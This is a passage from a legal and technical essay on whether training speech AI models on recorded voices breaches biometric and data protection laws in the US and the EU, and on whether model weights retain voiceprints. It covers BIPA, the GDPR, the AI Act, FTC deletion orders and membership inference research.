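| California Consumer Privacy Act (2018) | Voice characteristics that a company uses or intends to use to establish identity | Notice, with rights to delete data and limit some uses | Attorney general and privacy agency |

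A developer that computes all its measurements from recordings falls almost entirely outside Washington's 2017 statute. The state's 2023 act is potentially much broader, because it counts biometric data as consumer health data and covers people whose data a company processes in Washington, even if they live elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon avoided liability under BIPA partly because their work on the IBM face dataset took place outside Illinois, but under the 2023 act, using a data center in Washington could bring a company within the law. The company could still argue that the data does not identify anyone, or that a podcaster's voice has nothing to do with health.

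Colorado's amendment, in force since July 2025, nearly codifies the capability rule that judges have applied to BIPA. The amendment covers measurements that can be processed to identify a person, whether or not a company does so. But the state's separate definition of "biometric data" excludes recordings and data generated from them unless a company uses the data for identification. Developers can therefore argue that some of the law's duties do not apply to ordinary training.

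The California Consumer Privacy Act depends more on what the company does with the data. A voice recording from which software can extract a voiceprint can be biometric information, but only if the company uses or intends to use the data to establish identity. The act generally lets a company collect such data from adults without prior consent. Its exception for publicly available information does not cover biometric information collected without the person's knowledge, so if a company secretly profiled a podcaster's voice to recognize them, the podcaster would keep their rights under the act.

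Another California law may be more useful to people who suspect that a developer trained on their voices. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to publish a summary of their training data, including where the datasets came from and whether they contain personal information. The law should cover models that generate speech, but it is less clear whether it covers models that only transcribe it. Developers do not have to list individual recordings, so a broadcaster like Carol Marin might learn that a company had trained on public audio without learning whether it had used her programs.

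## What the GDPR requires of voice data used in training

In Illinois and Texas, a speech developer has biometric duties only if it takes a voiceprint. But a company subject to the EU's GDPR must comply from the moment it downloads a recording of an identifiable person, even if no software ever measures the voice. European disputes about training are therefore mostly about what can legally justify it and whether the much stricter rules of Article 9 also apply.

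### From recording to biometric data

Under Article 4(1), personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A podcast episode with the guest's name in the title plainly qualifies. Whether an unlabeled clip qualifies is less clear, because it depends on all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the speaker. Searching millions of hours of audio for one voice may return thousands of false matches, but the file's web address or the speaker's own words will often be enough to identify them.

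The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities agree on guidance, considers voice recordings especially hard to anonymize. Its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) explain that both what is said and the voice itself can identify the speaker. A developer should therefore assume that nearly all its training audio is personal data.

Biometric data is a narrower category because Article 4(14) requires it to come from technical processing and make unique identification possible. Under Recital 51, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify or authenticate the person.

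The EDPB's guidelines are inconsistent about voices. The main text calls voice data "inherently biometric", while a footnote applies the reasoning of recital 51 to voices, under which a plain recording would not be biometric data. During the consultation on the draft, the European Banking Federation objected to the "inherently biometric" statement because Article 4(14) refers to unique identification (EBF, 2021), but the EDPB kept it. The footnote is more faithful to the regulation, since the words about technical processing would be pointless if every recording were biometric data. The inconsistency matters less in practice because even the main text applies Article 9 only if the company processes the data to identify someone or the data is sensitive for another reason.

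ISCA SPSC-SIG, a group of specialists in speech security and privacy, objected to the word "unique". It told the EDPB that no technology offers "unique identifiability", because every method of identifying speakers yields only a probability. If "unique" were read literally, nothing computed from a voice would be biometric data. The EDPB evidently reads the word less strictly, since it treats the profile that a voice assistant uses to recognize its owner as biometric data.

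Article 9 adds a test of purpose. It restricts biometric data only when a company processes it to uniquely identify someone. In *Delgado v. Meta*, the judge held that BIPA applies if voice data could identify the speaker, regardless of the company's purpose. Under the GDPR, that capability makes the data biometric but is not enough to bring it under Article 9. The table applies both tests to the forms of voice data that developers handle.

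| Voice data | Biometric data under Article 4(14)? | Under Article 9 as biometric data? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored recording or transcript | No, if recital 51 applies to voices | No |
| Spectral features and hidden-layer outputs | Arguable, as identification needs a further step | No, if the company only transcribes or generates speech |
| Speaker embeddings that split one recording by speaker | Probably | Arguable |
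| Speaker embeddings that find the same person in other recordings | Yes | Probably |
| Voice profile for a login | Yes | Yes |

Splitting a recording by speaker is the hardest case. The developer does not want to know who "Speaker 1" is, but the software has to separate that voice from the others. The EDPB guidelines give some support to a broad reading of Article 9. When a voice assistant checks whether its owner is speaking, it also compares the voices of other people in the room, and the EDPB regards them as subject to biometric identification too. But the assistant is meant to recognize a particular person, and software that only divides up one podcast is not, so the developer has the better argument that Article 9 does not apply. The developer would probably lose that argument if it kept the embeddings to follow a speaker from one podcast to the next.

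In its guidelines, the EDPB considers explicit consent the only exception that seems to fit when a company wants to recognize users by voice. The company should offer another way to log in, because otherwise the consent is not free. The EDPB also recommends that recognition start only when the user asks for it, and that the user's device create, store and compare the voice profiles so that they never reach the company's servers.

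### What speech reveals about the speaker

Article 9 also covers data that reveals a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. A recording can fall into these categories even if nobody tries to identify the speaker by voice.

Speech can disclose sensitive information through its words or its sound. A podcast guest may talk about her depression or her mosque. Nautsch and colleagues cite research on diagnosing illness and recognizing ethnicity from speech, and note that some researchers claim to predict sexual preferences from it. They conclude that speech data is likely to qualify as sensitive.

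The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, has read this part of Article 9 broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, it held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner online was processing of special category data, because the name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the ban applies whether or not the inference is correct and whether or not the company wants the sensitive information. In 2024 it treated orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as health data.

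The 2023 ruling also holds that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them during collection, Article 9 covers the whole set as soon as it "contains at least one sensitive data item". A pretraining set with a million hours of interviews will contain many. A developer could try to filter them out, but the filtering software would have to analyze what people said about their health or religion.

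Developers can argue that a voice suggests many personal traits without revealing them. Recital 51 states that photographs are not systematically special category data, even though they usually show a person's skin color, and an accent is often a weaker clue to ethnic origin than a face. This argument is reasonable for the sound of a voice, but it does not cover the words spoken, because a speaker who describes her own depression has disclosed health data on any reading of the GDPR.

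### Training on a company's own users

Even where Article 9 does not apply, a developer needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Companies that train speech models mostly have to choose between consent and legitimate interests.

A contract with the user will rarely be a sufficient legal basis for training on their voice data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that an assistant must process a spoken request to carry out its contract with the user. But a company may also send recordings to human reviewers and then add them to its training data, for example when a user has to repeat a command three times because the assistant misunderstands it. The EDPB does not consider this review and training necessary for the contract, because the assistant already worked when the user got it.

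Consent must be specific to each purpose. For example, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says users should be able to decide separately on human review of their transcripts and on voice identification, so a single "Agree" button for everything would not be enough. If a user withdraws consent, the company must stop training on that person's recordings and delete them unless it has another valid reason to keep them. The EDPB's guidelines do not require the company to delete a model it has already trained.

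Consent matters even more because of the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law that generally requires it before a company stores or reads information on someone's device. There is an exception for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the person has requested, which covers carrying out a spoken command but not training. The EDPB warns that relying on legitimate interests to process the data afterwards could undermine this protection. It also advises companies to use the voices of people without accounts only to carry out their requests, which would rule out training on the voice of a visitor who asks a friend's smart speaker for the weather.

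A company may therefore need consent to train on its own users' commands but not on a stranger's podcast, which it can download from a public website without accessing the stranger's device. This difference is hard to justify from the speakers' point of view, since users at least know they are talking to the company's product.

### Legitimate interests in three steps

Developers who train on public recordings usually rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), because they cannot ask millions of strangers for consent. In September 2024 the Irish authority, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the EDPB how this basis applies to AI models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, sets out a three-step test. A developer must pass every step and document its reasoning.

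The first step is to identify a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB accepts the development of a conversational agent as a possible example, so a company building a transcription or voice assistant should meet this requirement easily. An interest described only as "future AI products" would probably be too vague.

The second step is to determine whether the processing is necessary. It is necessary if it serves the purpose and no less intrusive method that works just as well is reasonably available. The EDPB tells authorities to look particularly at the amount of personal data. Paying speakers for recordings is a possible alternative, but the dataset that Meta's partners collected this way has less than a thousandth of the audio that MOSS-Speech used. The developer therefore has a fairly good case for using public audio, though this does not establish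 that every extra million hours is necessary. A developer that reported almost no improvement from doubling its data would have trouble justifying the added data.

In the third step, the developer weighs its interest against those of the speakers. Relevant factors include the sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected, the possible consequences for them, and whether any are children. The EDPB warns that web scraping can have a significant impact because it is large-scale and indiscriminate. It also wants authorities to consider whether a company limits harmful uses of a generative model, such as deepfakes. A model that clones voices should therefore be harder to justify than one that only transcribes.

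Much depends on what speakers could reasonably expect. The EDPB considers whether the data was public, where it came from, whether the speaker has any relationship with the developer, and whether the speaker knows the recording is online. Mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself show that speakers expected it. Someone who recorded a radio interview in 2012 probably did not imagine that a company would use it to build a synthetic narrator. A host who uploads an episode today is more likely to know that AI companies collect such material, but may not accept the practice.

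If the balance seems to go against the developer, the developer can add safeguards beyond what the law requires. The EDPB suggests leaving time between collecting the data and using it, so that people can object, and respecting websites' instructions not to scrape them. It also suggests an unconditional opt-out, which goes further than the right to object in Article 21. Under that article, a person must give reasons relating to their own situation, and a company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

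These safeguards suit websites and user accounts better than voices. Only the broadcaster can block a scraper, not a guest on the program. If a guest asks a developer to leave out her voice, the developer has to find it in audio that it may never have labeled by speaker. Searching by voice would require computing embeddings for everyone else and using them to identify her, so Article 9 would apply again. A developer that keeps each file's web address could instead look for the programs she names.

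Speakers also need to know about the training before they can object to it. Article 14 requires a company that obtains personal data from a source other than the speaker to inform the speaker, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says scrapers may rely on this exception only when they fully meet its conditions.

### Why Article 9 needs a separate exception

A developer that passes the three-step legitimate interests test has satisfied only Article 6. Special category data also needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2), which do not include legitimate interests. Most concern matters such as employment, health care or court claims. Some allow research or work in the public interest, but they depend on EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A commercial developer can usually rely only on explicit consent or the exception for data that the person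 has "manifestly made public".

Posting something online does not always qualify it for that exception. As the EDPB recalls, the Court of Justice asks whether the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. Nautsch and colleagues contrast people who share information on their own websites with people whose information appears in a newspaper or broadcast, and suggest the same distinction applies to recordings.

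A podcast host who discusses her own illness in an episode she publishes has made that information public. There is a good argument that a guest who tells the same story in an interview, knowing it will go online, has done so too, even though someone else uploaded the file. A person filmed by a passer-by has not, and neither has the guest's brother if the guest mentions that he is also ill. The developer, which probably doesn't know the brother exists, would need a different exception for what the recording reveals about him.

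Publishing a recording of a voice may not make new measurements of it public. A speaker who publishes a recording lets anyone hear her voice, but she has not published a speaker embedding, which did not exist until the developer computed it. A 2024 Court of Justice ruling supports this reading. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and the court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about it from outside its platform. Even if an embedding contains no information that was not already in the recording, as a developer could argue, Article 9 singles out biometric identification because of what a company can do with it.

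### The Cologne ruling on Meta

Opinion 28/2024 does not analyze Article 9. A German court had to do so in May 2025, when a consumer organization from North Rhine-Westphalia sought an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts and comments of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the order on May 23, four days before the training was due to start.

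The court accepted Meta's legitimate interest. It saw no less intrusive method that would work as well, and counted in Meta's favor that the company used only public material, removed details such as full names and phone numbers, and let users object or make their posts private. On Article 9, which generally bans processing sensitive data, the court held that users who posted sensitive facts about themselves had manifestly made them public. For facts about other people, it held that the ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks the company to remove the data. It based this on a 2019 Court of Justice ruling about search engines, which also cannot check every page in advance.

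That second conclusion would solve much of the problem for speech developers, including the case of the guest's brother, but it is the most doubtful part of the ruling. The Court of Justice adapted the ban to the role of a search engine, which helps people find pages that others have published, whereas a developer chooses to build a dataset for its own product. The Cologne reading is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 judgment, under which a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under Article 9 even if the person concerned has made no request.

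The ruling came in summary proceedings and does not bind other courts. The facts were also unusually favorable to Meta, which knew its users, had told them about the plan and gave them a form for objecting. A company that scrapes podcasts has none of these advantages. It also cannot remove identifying details as easily as Meta could delete a phone number, because the voice itself may identify the speaker.

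### Enforcement over voices

European authorities have acted against several organizations over voice data, mainly for how they treated their own customers. The largest deletion followed an order in the United Kingdom, which still applied the GDPR at the time and has since kept a similar law. In January 2017 the tax authority, HMRC, began asking callers to some of its helplines to repeat a phrase so that it could recognize them later. After a complaint from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the Information Commissioner's Office found that HMRC had not given callers enough information or a real chance to refuse. In May 2019 it ordered HMRC to delete every voiceprint for which it lacked explicit consent. HMRC deleted about five million voiceprints and paid no fine.

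A speech developer can incur a large fine under the GDPR's ordinary rules even if it makes no voiceprints. Budapest Bank used AI software to search recorded customer-service calls for keywords and signs of emotion, and to rank dissatisfied customers so that staff could call them back. The software did not try to recognize anyone. Callers knew that the bank was recording them but not that software would assess their mood. The bank relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined it 250 million forints, about €700,000 at the time, because it had not properly weighed its customers' interests, informed them or given them an effective right to object.

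The cases closest to training concern people who listen to recordings to correct a voice assistant's mistakes. In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that it had heard more than 1,000 leaked Google Assistant recordings, including 153 that the device should never have made. The Hamburg authority opened urgent proceedings, and Google agreed to suspend human review of recordings in the EU for at least three months. Apple stopped its review program and later resumed it only for users who opted in. In its guidelines two years later, the EDPB told companies to delete accidental recordings immediately and to give reviewers only the data they strictly need, without names.

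In October 2025, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into Apple's Siri recordings after a French human rights group filed a complaint. The complaint was based on the account of a former contractor who had listened to the recordings in Ireland. Apple says it tightened its practices in 2019.

People can also sue, sometimes under older laws. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTube publisher to pay a German voice actor €4,000 for using an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. The claim rested mainly on German personality rights, and the award roughly matched what the actor could have charged for a license. None of these cases decided whether a developer may pretrain a speech model on public recordings.

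### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may settle part of that question before the courts do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Its proposed Article 88c would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the proposed provision, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They asked for more clarity and transparency if lawmakers kept it. The member states also opposed it in April, when Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described their draft. They had changed their minds by October 21, when the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments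 had agreed on a negotiating position that includes the provision, renumbered as Article 88bis.

According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the proposed change would let a company process personal data to develop or operate an AI system on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. The company would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which requires this. Safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever the legal basis.

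noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded in Vienna, reads the text very differently. Its *AI* argues that companies would automatically be assumed to have an overriding interest, and that the safeguards merely repeat duties they already have. Schrems called this "digital expropriation". The safeguards do seem to repeat existing duties, at least for the ordinary right to object. The claim about an automatic overriding interest is harder to reconcile with the reference to Article 6(1)(f), which requires a balancing test, though a company would surely argue that lawmakers had already done most of the balancing.

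The Council's text also has a narrow exception for special category data. According to Cornelißen, it allows such data in a training set only as a residue that the company did not set out to collect. A company that finds any must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

This would help a developer whose recordings include a podcast guest who happens to mention her depression, but not one that deliberately computed embeddings to identify speakers, because that processing isn't incidental. It also works badly for sensitive information conveyed by the sound of a voice. If an accent counts as revealing ethnic origin, almost every recording contains sensitive data, and a developer could delete it only by discarding the audio or altering the voice.

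Two other changes could affect voice data. One concerns biometric verification. The Commission's version covered cases in which the biometric data, or the means of using it, stays under the person's sole control. A voice login might qualify if it keeps the voiceprint on the customer's phone, but would not if a bank stores voiceprints centrally. The Council's position adds safeguards, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Under the other change, pseudonymized data would not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. A developer that buys recordings without names might try to use this rule, but the speakers' voices could still identify them.

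None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, judges that the Council's position would make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of privacy. Cornelißen reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI provision, possibly because Germany's main complaint concerned trade secrets. The European Parliament must agree on its own position before negotiations can begin, and Cornelißen expects that in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described Parliament's camps as still far apart in early October.

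The Council would keep the ePrivacy rule on devices, with a limited list of exceptions for purposes such as security and audience measurement. Training is not among the exceptions Cornelißen lists, so a company may still need consent to train on recordings it takes from a user's smart speaker, even if Article 88bis passes.

### The AI Act's rules on voice biometrics

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates what companies do with finished systems. Its definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's because it does not require the data to allow or confirm unique identification. Measurements of pitch or tension that reveal only a speaker's mood can therefore count as biometric data under the Act.

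Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned a few biometric practices. Companies may not infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, call centers may not use voice to track their employees' anger, but they may track their customers'. Budapest Bank's analysis of callers would therefore not fall under this ban, though it would still fall under the GDPR. The act also forbids systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. An audio language model is not illegal merely because it can guess such traits, but a company that used one to sort callers by religion would break the law.

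Another ban, a response to companies like Clearview AI, covers the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It does not mention voices, so a company that scraped podcasts to build a search engine for voices would be subject to the GDPR instead.

The act treats some other systems as high-risk, including those that identify people remotely and those that recognize emotions where this is still legal. Their developers must manage risks, check their data and provide for human oversight. A system that only confirms a caller's claimed identity is exempt, so most voice logins fall outside these rules. The duties were to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026),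 and the change took effect in July.

Two of the act's duties more directly affect how developers obtain speech for pretraining. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. They must also publish a summary of their training data, including the main websites they scraped. Like the summaries California requires, it need not list individual recordings. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that can only transcribe speech, because they are not general enough, but a large model that converses aloud could well be covered.

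## Whether trained weights hold voiceprints, and what deletion means

A company that trained a speech model on someone's recordings without permission can delete the recordings and still have the model. The journalists suing Google therefore want the court to order the company to destroy or retrain its voice models. Loevy & Loevy argue that the plaintiffs' voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" of those models, so that "the biometric data and the product are the same thing". In the musicians' case, Google replies that the musicians have found no voiceprint in the 800 million public weights of its Magenta RealTime model, nothing in the model's structure that fits their theory, and no singer a listener could recognize from the output.

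To test whether trained weights hold voiceprints, researchers run the model and check whether it behaves differently with people from its training data than with other people. Nobody can settle the question by reading the weights, because they are unlabeled numbers and no particular group of them corresponds to Carol Marin.

### Storing a voice and imitating one

A model cannot store most of the audio it is trained on. A million hours of speech contains about 58 trillion air-pressure readings, or 72,000 for each weight in an 800-million-weight model the size of Magenta RealTime. Speaker embeddings are far smaller than recordings. A model that size could hold about three million embeddings of 256 numbers each if its weights stored nothing else. Training does not reserve weights for embeddings, but a model's size does not rule out the plaintiffs' theory.

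Research on text models offers a way to test whether a speech model's weights hold voiceprints. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses "extraction" to mean getting a model to output specific training data. If the output is long and distinctive enough, the only plausible explanation is that the weights store it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences, and notes that they are more likely to memorize text that appears many times. If speech models behave similarly, they are more likely to memorize recordings of a radio host whose programs appear on several websites than those of a guest who gave one interview.

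Extraction tests need a comparison with material that was not in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that a capable model asked to repeat a passage will do so about equally often whether or not it trained on that passage, because it copies from the prompt. Similarly, if a user supplies three seconds of Marin's speech and the model continues in her voice, it may have drawn everything it needed to imitate her from the clip.

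*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the two explanations. The researchers trained a speech synthesis model on 50,000 hours of speech from about 7,000 people, then trained it again from scratch without ten of them. Each model imitated those ten people from three-second clips, and a speaker-recognition system scored how closely the imitations matched the real voices. Real clips of the same person averaged 0.66 on this scale, and clips of different people averaged 0.09. Imitations by the model trained on the ten people's speech scored 0.708, and those by the model trained without it scored 0.687.

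The second model had never trained on the ten people, so its weights could not have stored their voices, yet it imitated them almost as well. The journalists therefore cannot prove storage by showing that a Google product can clone Marin from a clip. The small difference between the models could come from the recordings the second model lacked or from chance variation between two training runs. The ten people had contributed an average of only about 20 minutes of speech each. A broadcaster with hundreds of hours in the data might leave a larger trace, but this experiment did not test that.

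### Detecting who was in the training data

Membership inference estimates whether particular data was in a model's training set. *SLMIA-SR* (2023) defines a version for speakers, which tests whether a model trained on any recording of a person. The tester can use other recordings of the same person, so a narrator would not need to guess which of her audiobooks a developer had copied.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen member of the training set higher than a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

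Cai, Zhang and colleagues report the strongest results for speech in *Hearing the Whispers* (2026). They fine-tuned three speech synthesis models on 3,000 or 5,000 sentences from fewer than 50 people. To test whether a person was in that data, they gave the model a recording of the person and its transcript, had it generate the same words in the same voice, and compared the speaker embeddings of the original and the copy. The models copied voices more faithfully when those people were in the training data. The AUC for detecting whether a speaker was in the data ranged from 0.84 to nearly 1, depending on the model and the data. For detecting individual recordings, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and the test still worked when all the recordings not used in training came from people in the training data.

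In one setting, using three recordings per person, the test correctly identified 85% of training speakers and wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders. The strength of a positive result as evidence in a lawsuit depends on how likely the person already was to be in the data. If a developer had used 100 people out of 100,000, the test would correctly flag 85 of them and wrongly flag 999 others, so only about 8% of the people flagged would have been in the data. For someone who already had an even chance of being included, a positive result would raise the probability to about 99%. A positive result would therefore be stronger evidence for a prolific broadcaster, who is more likely to have been included, than for a one-time guest.

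These conditions made detection easier because each person contributed dozens of sentences to a small dataset that the models were trained on last. In a pretraining run, the same sentences would be a tiny part of millions of hours of audio. The experiment is good evidence that a model adapted to a few narrators keeps traces of them, but much weaker evidence for the journalists' claim, which concerns pretraining.

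Cai and colleagues also located the traces within one model, CosyVoice2, which has one component that predicts tokens and another that turns them into sound. Speakers remained almost fully detectable when only the sound-producing component was fine-tuned, but the AUC was 0.73 when only the token-predicting component was. The *Marin* plaintiffs allege that their voices are in a model that predicts tokens, the kind of component that held weaker traces in CosyVoice2. The comparison is imperfect because CosyVoice2's tokens mainly represent the words, whereas those of Google's SoundStream also describe the voice.

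Audio language models are harder to test. In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos published in 2026 and fine-tuned three older models on half of them. They had each model generate questions about a recording and measured how confidently it answered them. The AUC was at most 0.60, even though each training recording had gone through the model more than 20 times. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the recordings not used in training, the method identified only 6% to 10% of those that were.

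The AUC rose to about 0.82 when the researchers used the questions and answers from training. A podcaster would not have these, because developers write them privately. A court could order a developer to hand them over, but it could also order a list of the training recordings, which would make the test unnecessary.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, came closer to testing large-scale training. They studied two models whose developers had disclosed all their training data, so they could test the models without fine-tuning them. On LibriSpeech, a common collection of audiobook recordings, the attacks appeared to identify one model's training clips well, with an AUC of 0.94. But a simple classifier that never used the model could tell LibriSpeech's training clips from its test clips with an AUC of 0.998, using only differences in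 the sound. On two datasets without such differences, the attacks did no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.52.

This finding also casts some doubt on older results. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) describes research that detected whether clips and speakers were in the training data of models pretrained on unlabeled audio. Unless those researchers ruled out similar differences between their datasets, they may have detected those differences rather than the model's memorization of its training data.

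Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models memorized particular combinations of voice and words, because the remaining signal disappeared when a synthetic voice read the same text. This evidence is weak. The largest drop in AUC for speech was on a dataset where the simple classifier had also done better than guessing, and on the best-matched speech dataset the AUC fell only from about 0.52 to 0.50. In addition, both models output text, a task for which a speaker's voice matters less than it does for generating speech.

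### The missing test of Google's argument

Magenta RealTime is a poor test of whether trained weights hold voiceprints. Google's documentation describes its training data as mostly instrumental stock music, and the model is unlikely to sing actual words. If its weights contain no singer's voice, that tells us little about Lyria, which sings lyrics, and even less about a model Google trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech.

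A better test would have a speech model generate thousands of voices without being given a voice sample. The model that Kim and colleagues used can do this, and it produces a different voice each time. Researchers could then check whether the generated voices resemble people in the training data more closely than a matched group of people who aren't in it.

The outsiders are essential because many voices are alike. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) compared speech a model generated from one person's clip with the voices of 14 other people. On average, its similarity to the closest of the 14 was 0.91, above the 0.86 at which the study's software treats two voices as the same. With 99 other people, the average was 0.94. A generated voice could therefore sound like Marin by coincidence.

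By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published such a test on a large pretrained speech model. Outsiders would struggle to run one on Google's models because they do not know who is in the training data, but an expert with access to that data through discovery could run the test.

GPT-4o's ability to name some public figures from their voices is still the closest thing to direct evidence that trained weights hold voiceprints. It did well with Donald Trump and poorly with a poet, so it may also recognize a famous broadcaster, but probably not most of the people she interviewed.

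### When weights count as biometric or personal data

Under the rule that BIPA applies to data that could identify someone, the journalists would have to show that a person could use Google's weights to identify them. Membership inference does not show this, because the tester must already have a recording of a known person and learns only whether the developer probably trained on that person's speech. A positive result would instead help show that Google used the journalists' recordings, for which they have no direct evidence. A model that could name Marin from an unfamiliar clip of her voice would be much better evidence of a voiceprint.

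The plaintiffs could instead argue that the weights are "biometric information", which covers identifiers a company has converted into another form. But such information must also be "used to identify an individual", and a model that narrates audiobooks does not identify anyone.

If the weights do qualify, BIPA's deadlines for destroying voiceprints become very hard to meet, because a company cannot delete one narrator from the weights as it would delete a row from a database. The earliest deadline among millions of speakers could force it to retrain or destroy the whole model. A judge might see this as a reason to read the definition more narrowly.

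If the weights do not qualify as voiceprints, the company must still destroy any voiceprints it made, such as speaker embeddings saved while sorting its data. Destroying them would not undo a failure to get consent before collecting them. BIPA also lets judges grant injunctions and other relief, so a court might order a company to give up a model it built unlawfully, whatever the weights contain. However, the *Marin* plaintiffs ask for the destruction or retraining of models "that contain that data", which suggests that they expect to prove that the models store the data.

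The GDPR applies more broadly, because any personal data in a model brings it under the regulation. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. The EDPB rejected such a general rule five months later in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model anonymous only if personal data about people in the training set is very unlikely to be extracted from the weights or obtained through queries, even by accident. To judge this, authorities consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use, the same test they apply to an unlabeled recording.

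One of the opinion's examples is a generative model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic that person. Such a model cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce personal data. The results of Cai and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned on several dozen people may not be anonymous either.

A developer of a general speech model has a better case. When such a model clones a voice from a new clip, the user has supplied the personal data, so the result does not show that anyone can extract training data from the model. The developer would still need evidence, because the EDPB expects it to document how the model resists membership inference and the regurgitation or reconstruction of training data. The EDPB's opinion sets no numerical limit. An AUC of 0.52 would support the developer's case and 0.98 would weaken it, but it is hard to say how an authority would treat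 0.60.

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. An authority can still punish the unlawful training. If the model is not anonymous, speakers may have a right to have their data erased from it. An authority can order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if the order is proportionate.

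### Orders to delete models

The FTC has required companies to destroy models even though it had not established what the weights contained. It reasons that a company should not keep a product built with data the company obtained or used unlawfully. The four settlements in the table treated models differently.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
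| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Those photos, face embeddings made without consent, and models developed with users' photos |
| Amazon's Ring, 2023 | It let staff watch customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
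| Amazon's Alexa, 2023 | It kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and did not fully carry out parents' deletion requests | Inactive child accounts and certain recordings, but no existing models |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its face recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Images it had collected and models developed with them |

The Alexa case is the most relevant to speech. The FTC alleged that Amazon sometimes kept transcripts after parents had asked it to delete their children's recordings, and that it kept the recordings partly to improve Alexa's understanding of children's speech. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The order also bars it from using recordings covered by a deletion request to create or improve data products, including models. Amazon could keep the speech models it had already trained, although the Ring settlement, which the FTC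 announced the same day, required Ring to delete models.

The FTC had adopted its policy statement on biometric information two weeks earlier. The FTC warned in it that collecting or using biometric information secretly or in ways people do not expect may be an unfair practice in itself. A podcaster could reasonably describe training on her interviews that way, but the FTC has not tested the argument in a case about a speech foundation model.

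The rules on children's voices are more specific. In January 2025 the FTC finished amending its rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before online services collect personal information from children under 13. The amended rule's definition of personal information now includes voiceprints and other biometric identifiers that allow the "automated or semi-automated recognition of an individual". The FTC dropped a proposed phrase that would have covered all data derived from a child's voice. The omission matters less because the rule already treated an audio file of a child's voice as personal information.

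Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the FTC's changes to its children's privacy rule. They may not keep children's data indefinitely, and must have a written policy stating why they need it and when they will delete it. The FTC also explained that giving a child's data to another company to train AI is not integral to a service, so it requires separate parental consent. The rule covers services aimed at children and companies that know they are collecting a child's data, so it would usually not cover a developer that copies a podcast with a ten-year-old guest.

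### Removing one speaker from a model

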